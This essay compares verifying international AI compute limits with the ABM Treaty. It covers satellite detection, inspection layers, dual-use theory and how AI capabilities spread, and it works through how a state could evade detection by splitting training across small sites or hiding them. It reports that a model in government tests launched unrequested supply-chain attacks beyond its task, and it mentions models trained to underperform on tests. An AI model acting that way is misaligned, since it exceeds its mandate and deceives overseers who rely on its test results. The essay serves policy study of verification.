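Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a state wants to complete one in 90 days. Assume that it uses H100-class chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the state needs a computing rate of

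10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the run takes about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they need about 45 megawatts. The estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* of roughly 1 kilowatt per chip would give 32 megawatts.

A new 45-megawatt site would need only about a twentieth of the power of Colossus 2, but it is well above the size at which the classifier failed, so a satellite would have a good chance of detecting it. The state could use a smaller site by spreading the run over a longer period. Over a full year, the same run would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which is near the lower limit for detection. A radar designer could not make up for lower power by taking longer, because warheads arrive within minutes.

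A state that already has a very large data centre does not need to build anything. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas at the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100 chips. If all of them could work together at the same 40 per cent, they would finish the run in just under three days. Daily satellite photographs would show the same buildings before, during and after the run.

### What an exterior reveals

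The most important difference for verification is that observers could tell what a radar did by looking at it from outside, but they cannot tell what a data centre is computing that way. The size of a radar's antenna indicated its range, the direction it faced showed which part of the sky it covered, and its location showed what it could help defend. Changing any of these required new construction. A data centre's operator can use the same chips to train a model one week, answer customers' questions the next, and simulate the weather the week after, just by changing the software.

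Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre's hardware, but less about its use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips, and that it cost $9 billion. It also names four likely types of chip, but it lists the user, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as "speculative". If outside analysts cannot be sure who uses the chips, they are unlikely to know whether a particular training run has taken place.

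Utility records can help to identify a data centre because, unlike most commercial buildings, it draws a high and steady load day and night. But Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study has measured how often this method would raise a false alarm.

A data centre's location also doesn't show whether it is dangerous. A radar could only help to defend places within its range, but a model trained in one place can run anywhere. Negotiators therefore can't separate harmless data centres from dangerous ones with a rule about where they are built, as they did with early-warning radars.

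A limit on the connections between chips comes closest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, consider this approach promising. During training, chips need fast connections because they constantly exchange gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights. A model answering questions, by contrast, only needs to send and receive text. An agreement could require operators to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run.

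Such a limit resembles the outward-facing rule because it uses a physical arrangement to allow one use and obstruct another. But inspectors would have to enter the building to check the cables, and the limit would weaken as developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

### Distributed training and large-scale inference

Scher and Thiergart point out that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centres at once. They consider how a state might split a forbidden training run that needs 100,000 chips across twenty data centres with 5,000 each. If this cost 30 per cent more than training in one place, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

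In the worked example, a 30 per cent penalty would raise the number of chips from 32,000 to about 42,000. The state could split them among nine sites, each with fewer than 5,000 chips and using about 6.5 megawatts. All nine would be below the size at which the satellite classifier began to miss data centres. The state might not need new buildings, since Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 existing data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, because work per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

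Large-scale inference also makes monitoring harder, because companies build very large data centres to serve their customers, and from above these look the same as data centres for training. As more are built, an analyst can learn less from spotting a new one. The 45 megawatts in the worked example would be at most 0.25 per cent of the total power of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers. Copies of a model also have little need to communicate with each other, so an operator can spread them over many small sites. A state could then deploy a forbidden model widely without a large facility for a satellite to find.

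### Underwater and underground sites

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide a large data centre, using a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips as its example. It finds that a state could in principle hide one under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Few companies can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so other states could watch the suppliers and the ships during construction. The site would be much harder to detect once it was running, because its heat would be visible only in very shallow or calm water.

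A data centre in a mine or an excavated cavity would be much easier to maintain than an underwater one, and its builders could disguise the work as mining or civil engineering. The study suggests that it might be easier for outsiders to find than an underwater site once complete, but harder to find during construction. It concludes that evading a treaty with underwater sites is probably much harder than with the alternatives. This is only partly reassuring, because the alternatives include small clusters in ordinary buildings.

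Outside monitoring therefore works for AI indirectly, through data centres. Satellite images can reveal large data centres under construction and be used to estimate their capacity, without the host country's cooperation. They cannot show what the chips compute, and they may miss small clusters that could be combined in a distributed run. National technical means were the only formal method of verification under the ABM Treaty, and they were sufficient, but for AI they could only support other methods.

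### Methods inside the data centre

Researchers have looked for verification methods that use the chips, the cables and the workforce. In the scheme described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), states or companies would declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for. A verifier would have to check that the declared work took place as claimed, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters went undeclared. Satellite images help only with the last check, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement.

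They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle make all the checks on its own.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of the code and data that the chips run | Some chips have early versions | Whether a state could tamper with the chips or corrupt their design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Whether analysts could prove from the data that nothing else ran |
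| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar signals, checked against reruns of sample work | Could be added to existing chips, but the methods are incomplete | How much hidden work would fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and decide to report | Could start with little preparation | How many people a violation needs, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Could start with little preparation | Whether employees can lie convincingly |
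| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and computer networks | States already do this | How well it works, and whether third parties would believe it |

The layers that rely on people are the most ready because large AI projects employ many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A state that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need still more people, any of whom might talk. But this advantage may shrink as AI systems take over more of AI development, and a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team.

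Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Precise measurement might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Their proposals also cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so they would mostly miss a single copy of a dangerous model running on a few chips.

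Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion about technology but give more weight to access. Most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research, but they argue that inspectors could often do the same job if governments let them in. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The survey also recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because small clusters are hard to find. It cites an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search would lead inspectors to many buildings unrelated to the agreement, some of which run classified government networks.

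Ansari's April 2026 review of hardware mechanisms rates power monitoring as usable today, but only for rough detection. Meters inside chips would be much more informative. One design would place 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. They would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area, so there is room for them, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

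Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' safeguards do, because no device can withstand every attack by a determined state. A broken seal would at least give the other side a reason to ask questions. The evidence for all these proposals still comes mainly from engineering analysis and expert judgement. Inspectors have decades of experience with nuclear safeguards, but nobody has yet run a comparable system for AI against a government that was trying to cheat.

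### Whether rivals can observe AI

Baker expects that, with preparation, an AI treaty could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones. The preparations he recommends include inspection methods that protect secrets and a limited early system that governments could quickly expand. Nuclear verification also grew in stages. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

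AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is far more doubtful, and criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain control of the world through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This threat works only if the rivals know how close the project is to success.

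The critique gives four reasons to think that they would not know:

- Chips and data centres are an incomplete guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that it had developed for much less money and with less infrastructure than leading American models.
- A breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to detect it and respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, work on advanced AI, and intelligence agencies may not be able to watch them all.
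- Spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its technology, and could provoke the crisis that MAIM is meant to prevent.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage the service needlessly. It might also overlook a new model design that put China far ahead.

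Baker and AI Frontiers are discussing different tasks, so both could be right. AI Frontiers discusses whether a state can judge, largely by spying, how close its rival is to superintelligence. Baker asks whether inspectors can check, with the host's consent, that a rule on large-scale training is being followed. The second task is easier because an inspector looking for 32,000 undeclared chips does not need to know how capable a model trained on them would be. Similarly, American analysts could report a radar in the wrong place without knowing how well Soviet interceptors worked.

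AI Frontiers' first objection still applies to Baker's approach, because inspectors could verify a compute limit perfectly but miss dangerous models that needed less compute.

Nuclear history also favours inspections over satellites. The arms limitation treaties with the best records in Baker's study combined satellites with declarations and inspections on the ground. Where the United States and the Soviet Union relied on national technical means alone, they accused each other of violations several times, and the evidence was often ambiguous. Baker's optimism therefore applies to an AI agreement with inspectors, not to one that relied on Article XII's methods alone, and it depends on preparations that Baker and colleagues still described as incomplete in 2025.

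### Declared sites and deliberate concealment

An AI agreement could copy the treaty's deployment areas by listing the data centres that may hold large numbers of AI chips. Any large cluster elsewhere would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to argue about what it was used for, just as the treaty's siting rules avoided arguments about what a radar was for.

The ABM Treaty confined missile defences to agreed areas, which also limited what they could do, because interceptors around Moscow could not protect the rest of the country. A similar rule for AI would confine chips to declared sites as a proxy for confining AI capabilities. This would only make the chips easier to inspect, since people anywhere can use a model over a network. The rule would also need a registry and supply-chain controls, because satellites cannot search the rest of the country for chips as they could for radars.

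States could apply the ban on interfering with satellites to the monitoring of data centres without changing its wording, and could add a similar ban on tampering with any sensors that inspectors install.

The ban on deliberate concealment carries over directly to the parts of a data centre that a satellite can see, such as construction work, cooling equipment and power lines. A state that hid its chillers underground to mislead analysts would break it just as clearly as one that covered a radar. The ban does not work for the computing itself. Data centres have roofs, operators encrypt data, and customers expect their work to stay private. Article XII exempted current practices of this kind, but they hide a forbidden training run as effectively as deliberate concealment would. An AI agreement would therefore have to make operators declare what they run and let inspectors check it, which Article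 XII did not require of either country.

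## One military purpose, and a general commercial technology

Inspectors who enter a data centre to look for a forbidden training run will also see how the owner organises its commercial work and perhaps what it does for the armed forces. The parties to the ABM Treaty avoided this problem because they could check compliance from outside, and because an ABM system did little except stop missiles. A single AI model, by contrast, may write advertisements, find flaws in software and help plan a military operation.

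### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the prospects for arms control depend partly on two properties of a technology. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is "dual-use" is of little help in predicting whether states can limit it.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how long a state would need to convert the civilian version. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more closely states must monitor each other.

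Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration makes inspections risky, because inspectors learn about things outside the agreement. An inspector checking that a commercial factory makes no armed drones could also learn how many drones of every kind the country could build in a war. The two properties combine into four cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Expected result | Example |
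|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to an agreement | ICBMs since about 1970 |
| Low | Low | States need inspections and can tolerate them | Nuclear materials |
| High | High | States use their own intelligence or restrict inspections | Warships |
| Low | High | A "dead zone", where states need inspections but cannot tolerate them | Cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, from firearms to satellites, and split some into periods. The five cases that fell into the dead zone were cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, states reached an arms control agreement only on biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system.

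The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet ICBMs, so American negotiators asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the ICBMs were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

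Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In 1966 American analysts thought that the Soviet Union would have great difficulty hiding bombs in orbit. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Talks on such a ban failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Worsening relations could also explain these failures, but the two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the talks on space weapons were making little progress.

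This evidence is limited because Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves, rating each property only as high or low, and because five cases are too few to show that agreement in the dead zone is impossible. The theory is better at explaining what kind of verification states will accept than at predicting whether they will sign an agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe count missile defence as part of air defence, which they rate high on both properties. Military air defences have interceptors and very accurate radars that civilian sites lack, and they are placed beside almost every other kind of military unit. The ABM Treaty fits the prediction for this category, since the parties relied on their own intelligence. But the high rating for integration mainly reflects air defence against aircraft. ABM systems in 1972 stood in a few isolated places and had one purpose, so on their own they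 would probably belong with ICBMs in the most favourable category.

### How far ABM systems had a single purpose

ABM interceptors had no civilian market. Radars had more in common with civilian equipment, and the treaty's general limit on radar potential also covered radars for air traffic control, but the Department of State told Nixon that the limit would not affect any non-ABM radar the United States planned to deploy.

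Negotiators worried about the overlap between ABM systems and other military equipment. An air-defence system also consists of interceptors, launchers and radars, and the Soviet Union had thousands of air-defence launchers. If engineers could upgrade them to stop ballistic missiles, the cap of 100 ABM launchers in each area would do little to limit missile defences. The upgrade was difficult because an ICBM warhead arrives at about seven kilometres per second, more than twenty times the speed of most bombers. But an outsider could not easily judge how far an existing system was from being able to stop one.

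Article VI of the ABM Treaty forbade the parties to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode". The testing ban was easier to verify, because the other side could watch a test, while a capability is hard to observe. Article II strengthened the testing ban by counting as an ABM component any missile or radar of a type that a state later tested in this way. A single forbidden test could therefore put every air-defence missile of that type in violation.

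The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". The American delegation set out its own criteria in April 1972, which the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records among the unilateral statements. It would count a test if, for example:

- a launcher fired an ABM interceptor
- an interceptor flew against a target with the trajectory of a strategic missile, flew together with an ABM test at the same range, or climbed higher than defence against aircraft required
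- a radar took measurements of such a target during re-entry, or took measurements together with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same range

The criteria exempted radars used only for range safety or for recording a test. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence observed a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system operating during ballistic missile tests, and the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1975. The Soviet side replied that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety and instrumentation, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. In November 1978 the parties agreed on a statement about what the phrase meant. American analysts could tell that the radar was operating but not why, and the rule at least gave them a specific event to object to.

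By the 1990s the overlap had become a problem for the United States, which was developing defences against shorter-range missiles. Russia feared that the United States could use these defences against Russian ICBMs. The treaty had no threshold for what counted as a "strategic" missile. In September 1997 negotiators set one using speeds and distances.

The *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997) established that a system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty if its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. The *Second Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997) applied the same target limits to systems with faster interceptors and banned basing those interceptors in space, but it left each country to judge for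 itself whether these systems complied with the treaty.

The limits on target speed and range match because a missile needs a speed of roughly 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres. It needs about 7 to travel 10,000. A defence tested only against the slower targets was unproven against ICBMs, and radars could measure a target's speed in flight. Bill Clinton never submitted the statements to the Senate, so they did not enter into force. Negotiators had still been able to separate two closely related weapons by a physical quantity, though it took years of argument and left the hardest cases to each country's own judgement.

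### Where AI falls in the scheme

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and highly integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy, so they expect attempts to control it to fail. Any sign of a system's military purpose would be hidden in its software. A state that let inspectors examine the software might reveal weaknesses in its other forces or its companies' trade secrets.

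AI was not among the 24 technologies, however. The study covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them, so it leaves out computing, which enables other activities and is not a weapon in itself. Vaynman and Volpe excluded such technologies because states have had little reason to limit them, and a lack of agreements would therefore be little evidence about verification. They did give semiconductors and high-performance computers provisional scores, which would put both in the dead zone. Their forecast for AI extends the theory and is not a finding of the study.

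Cyber weapons are the nearest case they did study. Attackers and defenders use many of the same tools, such as Nmap, a free program that scans a network for weak points. A bank may need the latest attack software to test its own defences. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996, and Russia later proposed cyber disarmament treaties at the United Nations, but the United States opposed them.

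How hard AI looks to restrain depends on what inspectors examine. Nuclear inspectors check fissile material, which is a means of making weapons. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use such visits for industrial espionage, but only the nuclear industry's secrets were at risk. Counting the chips in a data centre is more like checking uranium than like reading a model's code, because it reveals how much computing power the owner has, which is sensitive, but not how the owner trains its models. The dead zone is therefore a greater obstacle to rules on models than to rules on chips.

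Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, makes a similar distinction between stages of development. He rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for compute, medium for software built around a model, and high for military hardware that might run a model. Data can reveal more about a developer's purpose at the fine-tuning stage, when it might be a set of satellite images of missile launchers rather than general text.

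Hickey uses missile defence as his example of hardware that reveals its purpose. The American Aegis system could stop only short- and medium-range missiles, so the United States could deploy it against Iran without seeming to threaten Russia's long-range force. He reports that Vladimir Putin supported such a deployment in 2009. A general-purpose model does not reveal its purpose in this way, because its owner can easily give the same weights a new task.

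### A dangerous capability in a commercial model

Hickey wrote in July 2024 that existing models were very limited in their ability to inflict harm. That is no longer true of hacking. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level on its scale of how dangerous a model's abilities could be. Its first model at the level below, "High", had appeared only seven months earlier.

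Astra is also OpenAI's main commercial product. The company began releasing it the same month, first to selected organisations, with ordinary ChatGPT subscribers to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version with these safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder corrupts software that the real target relies on. The targets in these runs were outside the task the testers had set.

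These percentages measure how often a model launched an attack it had not been asked to make, not how often it would succeed against a well-defended military network. But they show why a military capability can appear in a commercial model without a military programme. Customers pay for a model that can write and correct code, understand unfamiliar systems and keep working on a long task, and an intruder needs the same abilities. By contrast, an air-defence missile could not stop an ICBM until engineers redesigned it for that purpose.

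Conversion is also very fast. The main difference between the version OpenAI sells and the one the institute tested was a set of filters, which the company can turn off without any change that an outsider could see. Vaynman and Volpe consider how long a state needs to convert a civilian product, and few technologies could take less time.

### The claim that AI is an outlier on every dimension

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further than Vaynman and Volpe. This preliminary working paper compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions:

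- strategic value
- how far military and civilian uses can be separated
- verification
- damage to a state's reputation
- barriers to entry
- the availability of substitutes
- the time available to negotiate
- the overlap between economic and military motives

Dasdan rates AI least favourably on all eight and concludes that it is harder to govern than any weapon states have previously controlled.

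Some of these ratings exaggerate the contrast. Dasdan says nuclear technology can be separated into civilian and military uses, but Vaynman and Volpe use it as a leading example of a technology whose uses are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Dasdan describes biological weapons as observable, although the convention that bans them has no inspectors. He also calls AI fundamentally unverifiable because it is software, which overlooks the chips and data centres that large-scale training needs.

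The claim is more convincing about economic motives and substitutes. Nuclear power gave states a civilian reason to build reactors, while ABM systems had no civilian industry behind them, so the gap in economic motives between AI and missile defence is even wider than the one Dasdan describes. A state without missile defences could rely on the threat of retaliation instead, but a company or ministry that gives up advanced AI has no other technology that does the same range of work.

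### Capability tests and the ABM test rule

The ban on testing "in an ABM mode" suggests a similar rule for AI. States could forbid developers from testing a model against, for example, a simulation of a power company's control network. Like the American criteria of 1972, the rule would list specific events, so nobody would have to argue about a developer's intentions.

A ban on missile tests held back the capability itself, because commanders would not rely on an untested weapon. A similar ban on testing AI would fail, because a model can learn to hack during ordinary training even if nobody checks. The ban would leave that ability in place and stop developers and governments from finding out about it. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute know about Astra's abilities because they ran the kind of test that such a ban would forbid.

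Model tests are also much easier to hide than missile tests. Hickey points out that developers often test civilian models openly, while armed forces usually test theirs in secret.

An agreement could instead require developers to let outsiders test a model before its release. If a result exceeded an agreed level, the developer would have to take steps such as strengthening security or restricting sales. The institute's work on Astra shows that a government can get such access, including to a version without safeguards. But OpenAI was dealing with a friendly government and wanted to sell its product. Few states would let a rival examine a military model this way.

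The level would also be harder to set than the 1997 line. A target moving at 5 kilometres per second is equally fast on any test range, but the difficulty of a simulated network depends on who built it. If negotiators agreed on one standard network, developers could train their models to do badly on it, or real networks could change so much that the test result meant little.

The treaty's ban on testing therefore does not work for AI. The treaty also used tests to decide which equipment a rule covered, and rules for commercial models can do something similar by using the result of a supervised test as a proxy.

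### What inspections give away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) identifies monitoring as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, two states will arm even though both would be better off with a limit.

German disarmament after the First World War shows how much access a rule on general industry can require. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the Allies had to deal with some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both weapons and civilian goods. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits, which Germany accepted because it had lost the war, a position neither the United States nor China is in.

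In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would give warning without capping anything. Daley assumes that both countries want such an agreement, though they might not if a lead could last. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, their connections, the traffic between them and the training work itself. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and which sites did secret government work.

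It might seem that better monitoring technology would solve this problem. Daley argues that it can make agreement harder, through a cycle:

1. A state fears what its rival could infer from the monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
2. The rival has less data and is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Better analysis, much of it done by AI, reduces this doubt but also extracts more secrets from the same data. A series of monthly totals, for example, might reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments.
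4. The state now has to assume the worst about any data it releases, including what future AI systems might find in stored records, so it becomes more cautious.
5. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite the remaining doubt and demand more access, which revives the original fear.

The last step has a precedent in the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban, while the American government wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, not the result of a measurement. Opponents of a ban also stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but it was uncertain how well it would work in practice.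 The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley's cycle could plausibly make negotiations fail, but he does not show that this has already happened with AI. Better monitoring can also make agreements easier to reach. Reconnaissance satellites did so in the 1970s, because countries could use them to count silos without learning much about the rest of each other's industry. The cycle depends on monitoring that picks up valuable information unrelated to the rule, which is more likely inside a busy data centre than at a missile field.

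### Verification that discloses less

One reply is to design monitoring that reveals only the answer the inspector needs. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could lock its records of computing work with a code that prevents later changes, then prove that each run's total was below the limit without disclosing the figures.

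Even yes-or-no answers can reveal information if the inspector can keep asking questions. Suppose a run used between zero and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the inspector can ask whether it exceeded any figure he chooses. If he asks about the midpoint each time, each answer halves the range, and ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance as well as hide the records.

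Daley's general requirement, which he calls "filterability", is that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they were not meant to see. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he thinks no one has shown that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state. A proof about the records also does not cover computing that the developer never recorded, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips.

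These methods could move some AI rules out of the dead zone by reducing how much an inspection reveals. Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept, the question that divided the two sides in 1963.

### Limits on uses instead of models

Vaynman and Volpe suggest another approach for technologies in the dead zone: restricting what states do with them. A state would watch for the effects of a forbidden action without needing to inspect the technology. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also favour limits on particular military uses. They compare AI to electricity and liken a ban on all of it to a nineteenth-century agreement not to industrialise.

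Their most encouraging precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far. It forbids states to use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, rather than limiting the power of lasers, which would also have affected many harmless devices. A rule on AI could similarly forbid attacks on a hospital's computers without mentioning any kind of model.

Two other restrictions on weapons collapsed in wartime. Before the First World War, states agreed that aircraft could not bomb undefended cities, and maritime law required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them. Both rules allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally done better. They also find that states usually keep such rules because they fear retaliation in kind. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked,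 and Hickey notes that this is often unclear after a cyber attack.

A limit on uses also applies at a much later stage than the ABM Treaty's limits on radars did. A state that relies on a ban on cyber attacks learns of a violation when its networks fail. Such a ban may still be worth having, but it cannot replace advance warning.

Some uses of AI do leave physical evidence in advance. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limits on the size, weight or payload of weapons that contain AI, which inspectors could check without seeing the software. These limits resemble the treaty's limit on radar potential. For specialised weapons, physical limits can therefore stand in for a ban like the treaty's on giving other equipment a forbidden role. Such a ban fails for general-purpose models, because a model can acquire a forbidden ability without anyone deciding to add it.

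### The price of restraint

The ABM Treaty required both countries to give up a defence that nobody had proved would work against a large attack. The United States abandoned the Montana complex and, in 1976, closed the one in North Dakota a year after finishing it. The treaty left air defence, space tracking and civilian radar largely unrestricted. The losses fell mainly on military programmes and their contractors, and both governments saved money.

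AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's was more than $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). Investors have committed far more because they expect growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres. Many more people would therefore have a financial reason to oppose a limit on AI than ever had one to oppose the ABM Treaty.

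How much a limit would cost companies depends on what it restricts. A ceiling on future training runs would leave existing models on sale, so companies would lose future growth. A tight cap on chips would cost more, because companies need chips to serve current customers as well as to train new models. A ban on selling any model as capable as Astra would take a leading product off the market.

OpenAI sells Astra with the safeguards on and gives the full capability only to a small group of testers. This form of restraint keeps most of the revenue and makes misuse by customers harder, but it does little to reassure a rival state, which cannot tell whether the American government is using the version without safeguards.

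## Two states, and many developers

The ABM Treaty needed only two signatures because only the United States and the Soviet Union could build a missile defence large enough to affect the nuclear balance. Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons in 1972, but none had deployed an ABM system. The state ran the programme in both countries. Private companies built much of Safeguard, but the US Army was their only customer, so when the government gave up the Montana complex, nobody could finish it and sell it elsewhere.

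A third country could not undermine the treaty by building its own defences. The treaty protected each superpower's ability to retaliate against the other, and if Britain had surrounded London with interceptors, Soviet missiles could still have reached American cities. The greater risk was that one superpower would evade the treaty's limits by building defences on an ally's territory or helping an ally build them.

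### Article IX

To address this risk, each party agreed in Article IX not to transfer ABM systems or their components to other states or deploy them outside its own territory. According to the Department of State, the parties understood the ban on transfer to include technical descriptions and blueprints "specially worked out" for building such systems. The rule on where early-warning radars could be built also kept new ones out of third countries. In Article X, the parties agreed not to take on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty.

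The American delegation said that Article IX set no precedent for offensive weapons, whose transfer it considered far more complex. The United States had sold Polaris missiles to Britain in the 1960s, so a similar ban on transferring offensive weapons would have affected an ally's deterrent.

Article IX was easy to keep because no company had an export business in missile defence, and satellites could detect a large radar in a third country as easily as one at home. A leaked blueprint would have been harder to notice, but the country that received it would still have needed years of visible construction to use it.

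The number of parties to the ABM Treaty became a problem only after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, which left the Soviet ABM test range at Sary Shagan in independent Kazakhstan. In 1997 the United States signed a memorandum that would have made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty, but the memorandum never entered into force.

### How AI capabilities spread

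AI capabilities can reach another country or company by at least six routes. The times in the table are rough estimates, because most of these transfers happen out of sight.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Time it takes | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The whole model | Hours | Chips to run it |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Minutes to hours, once the thief has access | Chips to run it |
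| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | Weeks to months | A model to train, and chips to train it |
| Staff who change jobs | Know-how, including what failed | As long as hiring takes | Chips, data and colleagues |
| Research papers | Methods | Days to read, often months to reproduce | Chips, data and engineers |
| Independent rediscovery | The same ability, by its own work | Months to years | A full research programme |

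Publishing a model's weights makes the whole model available at once and cannot be undone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

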